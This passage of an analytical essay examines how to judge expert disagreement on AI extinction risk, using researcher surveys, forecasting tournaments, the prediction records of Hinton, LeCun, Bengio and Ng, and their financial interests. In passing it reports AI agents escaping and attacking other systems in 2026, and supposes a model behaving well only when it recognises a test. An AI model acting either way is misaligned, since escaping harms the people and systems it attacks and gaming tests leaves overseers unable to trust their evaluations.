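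Researchers might also say 5% when they mean something far smaller. In another study, members of the public gave estimates of extinction from AI almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. In *FAQ*, Grace doubts that this explains her result. A person who means one in a million would probably type 0 or 1, not 5. Respondents who had thought more about the subject also gave slightly higher figures, even though they presumably had more practice with small probabilities.

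The survey is useful for judging the pioneers' influence because Grace had asked the question about extremely bad outcomes before. The median answer was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Many researchers were therefore already concerned when Hinton left Google, and concern didn't rise afterwards. The share who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in the summer of 2022 to 38% in October 2023. The 2023 round covered more conferences, but respondents from the original two answered much like the rest.

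Over the same period, researchers' forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier. They seem to have concluded from ChatGPT and GPT-4, as Hinton and Bengio did, that powerful AI was closer. Hinton and Bengio also became more worried about catastrophe, but the researchers did not. This supports the view that the new models were better evidence about timing than about danger.

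The typical researcher in the survey agreed with neither Hinton nor LeCun. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Most (70%) also wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, but 55% of those asked thought people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

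### Who answered

Only 15% of the researchers invited to the survey responded, and worried researchers might have been more likely to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, speculates that such surveys attract junior people, who get less email and are more eager to give their opinions. Mitchell, who ignored her own invitation, also complains that the survey left out the leading venues for work on AI and ethics.

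Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the estimates. The median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and who were therefore unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear of AI. This is a strong reply to the charge that alarmed researchers produced the headline figure. The result leaves open Mitchell's point about ethics conferences, whose authors might well have worried about different things.

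Grace admits another limitation, which matters more for the extinction statement. The questions combine extinction with severe and permanent disempowerment, and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. Literal extinction could account for only a small part of the 5%.

### Surveys since 2023

Grace ran her survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The 2023 round is still the usual benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a November paper that put the same question to 241 language models, compares the models' answers with those of the 1,321 researchers. (The models learned from what people have written, so their 10% is hardly an independent opinion.)

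O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed people who had recently published AI papers. They invited 99,516 people in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. When asked to say in their own words what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control, which the researchers counted as a separate category. More people named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). On a separate question, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them.

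Karanam, one of the researchers behind the survey, wrote a popular account of it titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered, "Our survey suggests not." The survey doesn't support such a broad answer. A researcher may give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Researchers in the 2023 survey also rated false information the most worrying of 11 possible problems, and 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The two surveys are compatible, although their headline figures seem to conflict.

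O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's questions treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hide their uncertainty. That is a fair criticism of anyone who quotes the 5% alone. But their own survey asked for a single greatest worry, which hides even more because it doesn't measure how worried people are about anything else. Their response rate was also lower than Grace's. They report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the responses they analysed came from only 4.3% of the people invited.

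In a recent survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought, as LeCun does, that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. Another recent survey, by Bao and colleagues, found that 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. The 1,013 AI experts in a recent Pew Research Center survey were more optimistic than the public but also wanted more regulation.

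*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large study. It is a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. Nobody can tell which comments came from a Turing laureate, so prestige has little chance to influence the result. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk. They estimated that 18 of these each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. They gave the highest estimate, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and the design of weapons.

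These figures look far more alarming than Grace's, but "catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and a single severe hurricane can cause a loss that large. The figures are also averages across the panel, so a few very worried experts could have raised them. The study shows that many experts expect serious harm soon, but someone can expect that and still think extinction is very unlikely.

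All these people answered before AI agents escaped and attacked other systems in the summer of 2026. Nobody seems to have published a large survey yet showing whether those events changed researchers' minds.

### Familiarity with safety research

None of these surveys explains why researchers disagree. Field tried to find out in his 2025 survey of 111 experts by testing whether people who knew more about AI safety were more worried. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from safety research and four from ordinary machine learning, then rated how much they agreed with nine statements. Each then read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

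Experts' opinions formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated and believed people could switch off a system that behaved badly. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The second group tended to know more about safety research. Only 15% of people familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs" if they misbehave, compared with 41% of everyone else.

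Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not having read the research. That is possible, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23. Squared, that means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

The survey also can't show whether reading about safety makes people worried or being worried leads them to read about it. The sample included a few professional safety researchers, most of whom had held the same safety fellowship. They know the vocabulary and presumably chose the job because they were worried, so they alone may account for much of the correlation. And because responding was voluntary, the survey may have missed sceptics who knew the literature well and were tired of the subject.

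The randomly assigned reading passages were the only part of the survey that could test cause and effect, and they barely changed anyone's mind. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments, because only 87 people reached that part of the survey, about 20 per passage, and reading a few paragraphs is very different from knowing the literature.

Sceptics could apply Field's explanation to the other side too. The most worried people in his sample knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so each side has some reason to say that the other lacks relevant knowledge.

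The most useful result may be that many people held mixed views. Among Field's respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

### One researcher, one vote

A survey gives the same weight to someone who has studied a question for years and someone who has never thought about it. In Grace's survey, only 10% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs. People who object to relying on Hinton's prestige because neural networks are a different subject from AI risk should also object to relying on 2,778 researchers who have published machine learning papers.

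One remedy would be to give more weight to respondents who have studied the danger. This would probably raise the estimate a little, since those who had thought about it more gave slightly higher figures. But people who find a danger plausible are more likely to study it, and many who dismissed it after an hour's thought will have moved on, so the weighted estimate would partly reflect people's initial hunches.

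Asking more machine learning researchers doesn't supply knowledge that the whole group lacks. A thousand computer scientists know little more than one does about whether humanity could recover from a disaster. A survey that asked computer scientists about capabilities and epidemiologists about recovery would make better use of each group's expertise. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting, which is a separate skill.

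### Disagreement as a sign of an immature field

Yudkowsky and Soares take the spread of opinion among AI scientists mainly as a sign that the science is immature. On the website If Anyone Builds It, they write that roughly 100 out of 100 scientists on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that nuclear war risked a global catastrophe. AI scientists disagree about machines they have already built, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the field is at the stage of alchemy.

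An immature science is usually safe. Physicists couldn't have made an atomic bomb while they still disagreed about the nature of matter. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI is an exception because developers can train a system without understanding how it works inside, so its power can grow while the theory stays primitive. They grant that this doesn't prove the danger is real, but they think it means the experts' failure to agree is no reason for comfort.

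Comparing AI scientists to those of the Manhattan Project flatters them. The Manhattan Project's scientists were building a weapon, and they didn't need a mature theory to see that a war fought with such weapons would be terrible. AI scientists disagree about whether a machine built for useful work will be dangerous, which is much harder to tell. Experts in established fields also disagree when a question involves a whole society. Levy points out that researchers still dispute how the 2008 recession affected death rates. Some attribute hundreds of thousands of extra cancer deaths to it, while others find that mortality generally falls in a recession. The disagreement over AI could be partly of this kind, since the outcome depends so much on how companies and governments behave.

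But if Yudkowsky and Soares are even partly right, an average of opinions is worth less than it seems. Suppose that each researcher's estimate contains two errors, one that the whole field shares and one that is their own:

estimate = truth + shared error + individual error

Averaging 2,778 estimates shrinks the effect of individual errors by a factor of about 53, the square root of 2,778, if those errors are independent. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the estimates share. That shared error is probably small when people guess the weight of an ox, because they have all seen one. But a whole field can easily be wrong in the same direction about superintelligence, which nobody has seen.

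The 2023 survey seems to contain an error that averaging did not correct. As a group, the respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. AI systems were doing such mathematics within three years, so thousands of well-informed people had underestimated them. This doesn't mean they also underestimated the danger, but it is a reason not to treat their 5% estimate as a measurement.

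Grace defends a more modest use of the survey, as evidence of what AI researchers believe. It shows that some of them worry about extinction, though most don't expect it. People used to say that nobody who worked on AI was worried about extinction, which would have been a good reason for everyone else to relax. The survey can refute that claim, and also the claim that experts in general expect extinction, even if its median answer is far from the truth.

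### Judging the arguments oneself

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather have readers judge the arguments, whose quality they think is mostly evident from reading them. One attraction of this approach is that a good argument counts as much from an unknown person as from a laureate.

A beginner may not be able to tell a good argument from one that merely sounds good. Among the newcomers at Harvard, some of whom moved towards Soares's view, confidence in their own estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Those who moved may have heard a sound argument for the first time or may have missed what was wrong with it, and they would have felt the same in either case.

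Levy thinks laypeople have very little prospect of settling a technical dispute by judging the evidence directly, and he doesn't think Goldman's tests solve this problem. He illustrates the difficulty with track records using a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. You can tell that the new pads work, but not whether you needed them. Similarly, anyone can see that neural networks work, but this doesn't show whether their inventors are right that the world needs protection from these networks.

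He finds the same problem with credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, allied himself with campaigners who cast doubt on established science. Judging an accusation of epistemic trespassing also takes expertise. The physicist William Happer, who denies that people are causing climate change, looks like a trespasser, but climate science draws heavily on physics, and an outsider can't easily tell where his competence ends. A layperson who wants to dismiss Hinton as a trespasser has the same difficulty.

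Levy's argument also applies to surveys. A reader has to know something about question wording and response rates to choose between "researchers put extinction at 5%" and "only 3% of researchers worry most about it".

Levy probably overstates how helpless laypeople are. A careful reader can notice that Ng's three probabilities depend on one another, even without knowing what any of them should be. Spotting such a gap is a good reason to be less confident in a conclusion, though it rarely shows what to believe instead.

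Levy would improve the conditions in which novices trust people instead of trying to teach them to pick experts. He compares the problem to trade in growing cities. When buyers no longer knew sellers personally, reputation stopped protecting them from bad goods, and societies developed substitutes. Governments created some of these, and merchants created others by forming trade associations and stock exchanges. Levy wants similar protections for knowledge, so that reliable news sources reach more people, real experts are easier to find than charlatans, and institutions that the public already trusts endorse well-tested claims. Readers without any special skill could then follow the obvious signals and usually be right.

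For AI, this might mean regular surveys with published methods, more anonymous panels like Saeri's, and newspapers that report the spread of expert opinion whenever they quote a laureate. The International AI Safety Report already does some of this. But somebody has to decide which experts such institutions should promote, and Levy recognises that governments and companies would be tempted to abuse that power. His remedy is also slow, and it offers little help to a voter who has to decide this year whether to believe Hinton or LeCun.

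## How well eminent AI scientists have forecast AI

A voter deciding whether to believe Hinton or LeCun can look up what each has predicted in the past. Goldman thought such track records might be a layperson's best evidence. But a few correct or incorrect predictions are weak evidence unless forecasting AI is a skill people can learn.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about experts but mostly agreed. Kahneman was known for showing how often intuitive judgements go wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable signs of what will happen next, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those signs through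 long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions, and some can spot a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. Stock pickers fail the first because a stock's price already reflects any public information. Forecasters of distant political events fail it too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed highly educated political experts for years and found that their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

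A person can be skilled at some professional tasks but not others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but bad at noticing fraud. Experts often can't tell which tasks they lack skill in. When Kahneman was in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He still felt sure after the training school's statistics showed that his assessments were close to worthless.

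Designing neural networks meets both conditions. A researcher who changes a training method soon finds out whether errors fall, and Hinton has had about 50 years of such feedback. Predicting what AI will do in a year or two partly meets them, since performance has tended to rise with computing power and data, but a forecaster gets only a few rounds of practice in a career. Superhuman AI will arrive only once, and whether people would survive it depends largely on governments and companies, whose behaviour Tetlock's experts couldn't predict far ahead.

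Attempts to control AI produce feedback, but it may be misleading. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments like this. Their example is an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease he had predicted. A developer would also gain confidence from misleading results if a model behaved well only when it recognised a test.

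Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuitions, but an explicit argument can be sound even where nobody has any practice. Bengio's numbered steps, for instance, have to be checked one by one. Hinton, however, told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who puts a probability on AI doom is "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The conditions therefore do apply to his percentages.

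### What the four scientists predicted

The table lists some of the four scientists' more checkable public predictions, in their own words where the wording matters.

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ng, September 2014 | In five years, half of Baidu's queries would be "on speech or images" | Apparently wrong; most people still typed their searches in 2019 |
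| Hinton, May 2015 | Computers would have "common sense" within a decade | Largely right, at least in conversation |
| Hinton, November 2015 | Human-level AI "no sooner than 2070" | He had abandoned this by 2023 |
| Hinton, autumn 2016 | "Completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years | Wrong about timing, partly right about reading images |
| Ng, November 2016 | AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person under a second | Largely right, and far too modest about longer tasks |
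| LeCun, December 2016 | If intelligence is a cake, unsupervised learning is "the bulk of the cake" | Largely right about how developers came to train language models |
| Bengio, December 2019 | It would not be enough to "just get a bigger brain" | Mostly wrong up to GPT-4, less clear since |
| LeCun, January 2022 | Even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object moves with the table it sits on | Wrong within about a year |
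| Hinton and Bengio, 2023 | AI would match or overtake people in 5 to 20 years | Open until 2043 |
| LeCun, January 2025 | Within five years "nobody in their right mind" would make a language model the central part of an AI system | Open until 2030, with no sign of it yet |

Hinton's remark about radiologists is the most famous of these. "People should stop training radiologists now," he told a conference in Toronto, though he added that it might take ten years. Ten years have passed, and hospitals still need radiologists. In 2025 he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

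Hinton is too easy on himself here, because the advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only as a claim about the whole profession. The narrower claim about reading images has held up better. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, which reported its first results in 2023, AI support cut the work of reading breast scans by 44% without reducing the number of cancers found. Hinton knew how well neural networks could learn to read images, but he had no such experience of hospitals, where radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses. This looks like fractionated expertise, which is a reason to trust the pioneers more on what AI will be able to do than on what will follow from it.

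But LeCun and Bengio also made mistakes about what AI would be able to do. LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when somebody pushes the table, because everybody already knows. He concluded that no system, however powerful, could learn this from text. Language models soon answered such questions correctly. His broader point about the physical world has held up much better.

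Bengio made his remark at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where he argued that neural networks needed a way to reason slowly and deliberately. The abilities of GPT-4, which helped change his mind about AI, suggested that larger neural networks could achieve a lot. Since 2024, however, developers have trained models to work through a problem step by step before answering. This is fairly close to what he had said was missing, so he deserves some credit too.

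### Hinton's shrinking timelines

Hinton has revised his timeline for superhuman AI several times. In 2015 he gave The New Yorker a date of 2070. He later thought it was 30 to 50 years away, and in May 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he predicted 5 to 20 years "but without much confidence". Asked on the BBC programme *Newsnight* in September 2026 about AI killing everyone, he said it might happen within perhaps 10 years or even less, down from 30 to 50 years and then 10 to 20, according to 凤凰网科技's *"AI教父"辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026).

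These answers don't all concern the same event, but each one puts the danger sooner than the last. A good forecaster's revisions shouldn't follow a pattern. If E means the average of what the forecaster thinks might happen, then

E(next year's forecast of the date) = this year's forecast of the date

Hinton's run of revisions in one direction suggests that he has been too slow to change his mind, because a forecaster who expects to name an earlier date next year already has a reason to name it now. The evidence is weak, since three revisions would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

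His forecasts may still underestimate how fast AI is improving. In early summer 2026 he said AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade, according to Puresource News. By that autumn AI systems were already solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, judges Hinton's record much more harshly. "All of his predictions have been wrong," he told a New York Times podcast in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He also called the track record of people who predict AI doom "literally horrible" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). His claim about Hinton is false, because computers did acquire a good deal of common sense by 2025, as Hinton had predicted. Hinton's largest error about AI in general was to expect it to become powerful much later than it did. He also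 expected it to change one profession sooner than it did, and only that mistake is at all reassuring.

### Why remembered quotations mislead

If a scientist makes 100 predictions and 70 come true, a critic can quote five of the 30 misses and an admirer five of the 70 hits, both accurately. Neither list shows the success rate. People remember the forecast about radiologists because it was vivid and failed. They remember LeCun's cake analogy mostly because other researchers came to admire it. The table doesn't show a success rate either, because it contains only remarks that somebody thought worth repeating.

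Quotations also change as people retell them. In 快科技, a Chinese technology site, Huang says Hinton predicted that AI would completely replace radiologists within five years. Hinton said that AI would do better than radiologists and that it might take ten years, so Huang's version is easier to refute.

Other predictions are hard to score because they have no deadline. Hinton said in September 2025 that AI would create massive unemployment (Fortune, 2025), and *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reported a similar warning in November 2026. LeCun has predicted a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raise their prices, according to *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026). If the bubble hasn't burst in three years, he can say that prices rose enough or that it is still too early.

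The way scientists phrase their forecasts also affects how easily they can be judged. LeCun tends to say "never", which one counterexample can refute, while Bengio more often gives a range and a level of confidence. Forecasts like Bengio's are more useful to anyone who wants to act on them, but they are also harder to prove wrong. A fair comparison would require everyone to answer the same questions in advance, with dates and probabilities.

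### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In later, more encouraging work, Tetlock found that some people, whom he called superforecasters, consistently did well on questions about the next few months or so. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which he helped to found, brought superforecasters together with experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

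The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. According to Longterm Wiki, the two groups' views converged very little despite the structured debate.

Some participants blamed the debate for the two sides' failure to converge. In the comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one of them wrote that only about a third of the group had joined the discussion, and that one member had said humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. The commenter believed the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster, and said he wasn't one. Another participant thought most of those who feared AI knew machine learning only superficially. A biologist admitted copying the prevailing view on AI. These are a few unhappy volunteers out of 169, but their accounts make the failure to converge less informative, because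 the two sides may not have heard each other's best arguments.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI achieved on three benchmarks (standard tests) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
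|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. A likelihood ratio of two or three to one in favour of the experts is more realistic than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the figures in each column. Multiplying them treats the four outcomes as independent, but all four happened because language models improved faster than people expected, so they amount to little more than one surprise.

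The experts' advantage on AI may also come from a general habit of expecting fast progress. The median expert predicted that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts were also further off than the superforecasters about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. These were mostly different experts, but the pattern is a reason not to credit the AI specialists with special insight just because their field moved quickly.

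Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individually, however, they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate, and seems to have beaten the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The individual results fit what Kahneman and Klein report about other uncertain subjects. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, simple formulas beat human judges in 63 and lost in 8.

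The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and any of their beliefs about long-term risks, including extinction. This makes it hard to settle the dispute between Hinton and LeCun by their records. Most of the questions had nothing to do with AI, though, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may not help much in predicting superintelligence. A closer test is due in 2030. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance, and the superforecasters 1%, that Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AI with general human-level ability exists.

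### Newer panels

The institute followed the tournament with a smaller exercise on AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that 11 concerned participants and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading and arguing, and still ended up with median estimates of 20% and 0.12% respectively for an existential catastrophe by 2100. When asked whether AI would lead to some very bad outcome within 1,000 years, the groups gave medians of 40% and 30%, so much of their dispute was about speed. Too little discussion can't fully explain the gap in 2022, because these participants had plenty of time.

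In 2025 the institute asked a panel of biosecurity experts and superforecasters when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The median expert thought this would not happen before 2030, but when the institute helped to run the test, it found that a model OpenAI had released in April 2025 could already do it. The experts had also estimated that such a model would raise the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, so by their own reasoning the risk had already risen without their noticing. An expert on disease can be right about the effects of a capability without realising that it already exists, which is roughly the reverse of Hinton's mistake about radiologists.

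The most ambitious of these projects is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute started in 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, it surveys more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the industry each month, with new questions, and publishes reports on the results. In an early round, panel members on average gave a little under a one in four chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI would outdo any human software engineer. The questions have dates, so anyone will be able to check the answers. The panel should eventually show which kinds of expert foresee AI best, and this will be far better evidence than old interviews, though it doesn't yet provide much evidence about extinction.

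### What a figure of 10% means

Hinton's probabilities have changed less than his timelines. In a spring 2023 interview, he laughed as he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity between "naught percent and 100 percent". He would say only that it was "not inconceivable", according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. By 2025 he was giving a 10% to 20% chance that AI would take over, which he called a "wild guess" in Fortune.

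*Newsnight* interviewed Hinton on 9 September 2026, just after an Anthropic researcher had put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. (凤凰网科技 names the researcher as Jacob Coxon, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes the estimate to Evan Hubinger.) Chivers quotes Hinton as replying that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate". According to 凤凰网科技, he added that nobody knew how to make a good estimate and that it would be silly to say the chance was only 1%.

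The interviewer had supplied the figure, which can influence the answer. Kahneman and Klein describe how people first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 go on to give much higher estimates than people first asked about $30,000. Hinton had been saying 10% to 20% for some time, so he probably didn't get the number from the question, but the question may have made it easy to agree.

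His figure also stayed much the same while its meaning changed. His earlier figure for extinction, 10% to 20%, covered three decades. If p is the chance over n years and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

If the risk were the same every year, a 10% to 20% chance over 30 years would mean between 0.35% and 0.74% a year. A 10% chance over ten years would mean 1.05% a year, which is 1.4 to 3 times as high. The risk isn't really constant, since it depends on when superhuman AI arrives. Still, Hinton seems to use his figure more to say that the danger is serious than to measure it.

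Hinton has more or less said so himself. When Huang complained that the 10% was "not grounded on science", Hinton answered in the Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything specific. LeCun agrees that any such number is a wild guess, although he told Axios that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Both men distrust these numbers but still hold firm views about which ones are too high or too low.

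This is hard to justify. If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, Hinton can't know that 1% is silly. The superforecasters' median for the whole century was also well below 1%. He could reply that people who know nothing about a danger shouldn't be 99% sure of escaping it, but their ignorance is no more a reason to say 10% than 1%, and most dangers people have imagined never happened.

Waiting to see what happens won't do much to show which forecasters are better, either. Suppose one forecaster gives human extinction by 2036 a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If humanity survives, the first had given that outcome 90% and the second 99.9%, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.11 in favour of the second. An observer who began by trusting them equally should end up about 53% confident in the second.

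Hinton told the Guardian that you wouldn't get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Most passengers would also refuse a bus with a 0.38% chance, so either figure is high enough for Price's argument.

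## How interests and mutual influence change what an endorsement is worth

Forecasting records give laypeople little basis for choosing between Hinton and LeCun, so they may try another of Goldman's tests and ask what each scientist gains if people believe him. It also matters whether the scientists reached their views independently.

### Why testimony against interest counts for more

A statement is evidence for a claim only if the speaker would have been less likely to make it had the claim been false. If a chief executive would call AI safe whether or not it was, that reassurance has a likelihood ratio of one, and a listener learns nothing from it. If the same executive said that AI was too dangerous to sell, the statement would cost the company money, and few people would make it without believing it. American courts reason similarly when they let a jury hear a secondhand account of something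 an absent witness said against his own interests.

If making a statement harms the speaker's interests, that is evidence that the speaker is sincere, but a sincere speaker can still be wrong. Someone who gives a self-serving warning no weight should keep the estimate of the risk they had before hearing it, rather than lower it.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has one of the clearest interests in this dispute. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Huang told CBS in September 2026 that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that the AI leaders frightening people must have ulterior motives. Nvidia supplies the chips for much of the AI industry and had become the world's most valuable company, so his reassurance was predictable. But he also said that the AI companies were really asking for relief from existing laws, and people can check that claim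 against the companies' proposals whatever they think of his motives.

### What the four scientists stood to gain and lose

Hinton's May 2023 remark that he would be more credible outside Google, which people sometimes quote, was about his praise for the company. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?*, he wanted to say "a lot of good things about Google" and thought they would be "much more credible" once he had left. As for the dangers, he said he couldn't discuss them freely while Google paid him. Business Today (2025) reported that he later said, "You can't take their money and then not be influenced."

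Hinton calls the widespread belief that he made a sacrifice by leaving Google "a myth". He was 75, could no longer program well and had reached his planned retirement age, though he also wanted to speak freely. He had sold a company to Google a decade earlier. He therefore gave up much less by resigning than a mid-career scientist would have, and his warning is better described as disinterested than as a sacrifice.

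In a May 2023 interview, transcribed in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, Hinton said he would keep his investment in Cohere, which builds language models, partly because the people there were his friends. The investment gave him a small reason to play down the danger. Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, later published a blog post calling existential fear "a distraction" on the same day that Hinton was telling an audience about that fear, according to the Ottawa Business Journal. Hinton understands that financial interests can discourage caution. Fortune (2026) quoted him in June as saying that if he had stock options and wanted to get to a trillion dollars quickly, he would "just build a huge computer and get on with it".

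Bengio never took a job at a large technology company, so he had no such employer to protect in the spring of 2023. He risked losing his belief that his life's work was good, and perhaps some colleagues' respect. Since then his warnings have helped him become chair of an international report and get public money for LawZero. If governments stopped worrying about AI, LawZero would lose much of its reason to exist. It also benefits if people think the danger has a technical solution, so Bengio's alarm and his optimism of January 2026 both serve its interests.

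Fortune (2026) reported that month that Bengio had given LawZero a prominent board, partly to stop its work from becoming "a tool of domination". A board can guard against misuse, but it doesn't remove Bengio's interest as head of the laboratory. He held his views before LawZero was funded, so this interest doesn't make him insincere. But his change of mind in 2023 is better evidence than his warnings in 2026, because anyone would expect the head of a safety laboratory to give such warnings.

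LeCun spent 12 years at Meta, five as founding director of its AI research laboratory and seven as chief AI scientist (Fortune, 2025). His reassurances about AI suited the company. In The Obsolete Newsletter, the journalist Garrison Lovely retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* about a 2014 meeting at which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of what was then Facebook, tried to persuade Elon Musk to stop talking about the dangers of AI. Zuckerberg brought researchers including LeCun to help, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his would do harm with AI.

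But LeCun has said the same things since leaving Meta, so his salary there probably doesn't explain them. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop world models (Brown University, 2026) and gains if investors agree that language models are a dead end. When he held that opinion at Meta, it went against the strategy of his employer, which was turning towards more powerful language models when he left. His opinion was therefore better evidence then than it is now. It is harder to find a time when denying extinction risk did him much harm, apart from a public disagreement with two old friends.

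Ng also has an interest in reassuring people. His AI Fund starts companies that strict licensing could burden, and his DeepLearning.AI teaches a subject that frightened students might avoid. His general statements that the danger is exaggerated should therefore be discounted about as much as a safety laboratory's statements that it is serious. His calculation for the Senate forum needs no such discount, because readers can check each step and change the inputs.

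Hinton and Bengio were probably the least conflicted of the four when they first spoke out in 2023, which modestly strengthens their early warnings.

### Was the extinction statement marketing?

When the extinction statement appeared, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz pointed out that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque and speculated that the campaign might be connected to executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times compared this to the way social media companies had asked for regulation and then were included when legislators wrote the laws. Its columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that talk of an apocalypse was useful marketing for someone in Altman's position because it made the product seem immensely powerful.

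The heads of AI companies also had reasons to stay quiet, since fear of AI can bring unwelcome laws as well as publicity. Lovely argues that if talk of extinction were good for business, more of the industry's leaders would join in. In late 2024 he reviewed public statements by the heads of the largest technology companies and found that only Musk had explicitly said AI could threaten humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped".

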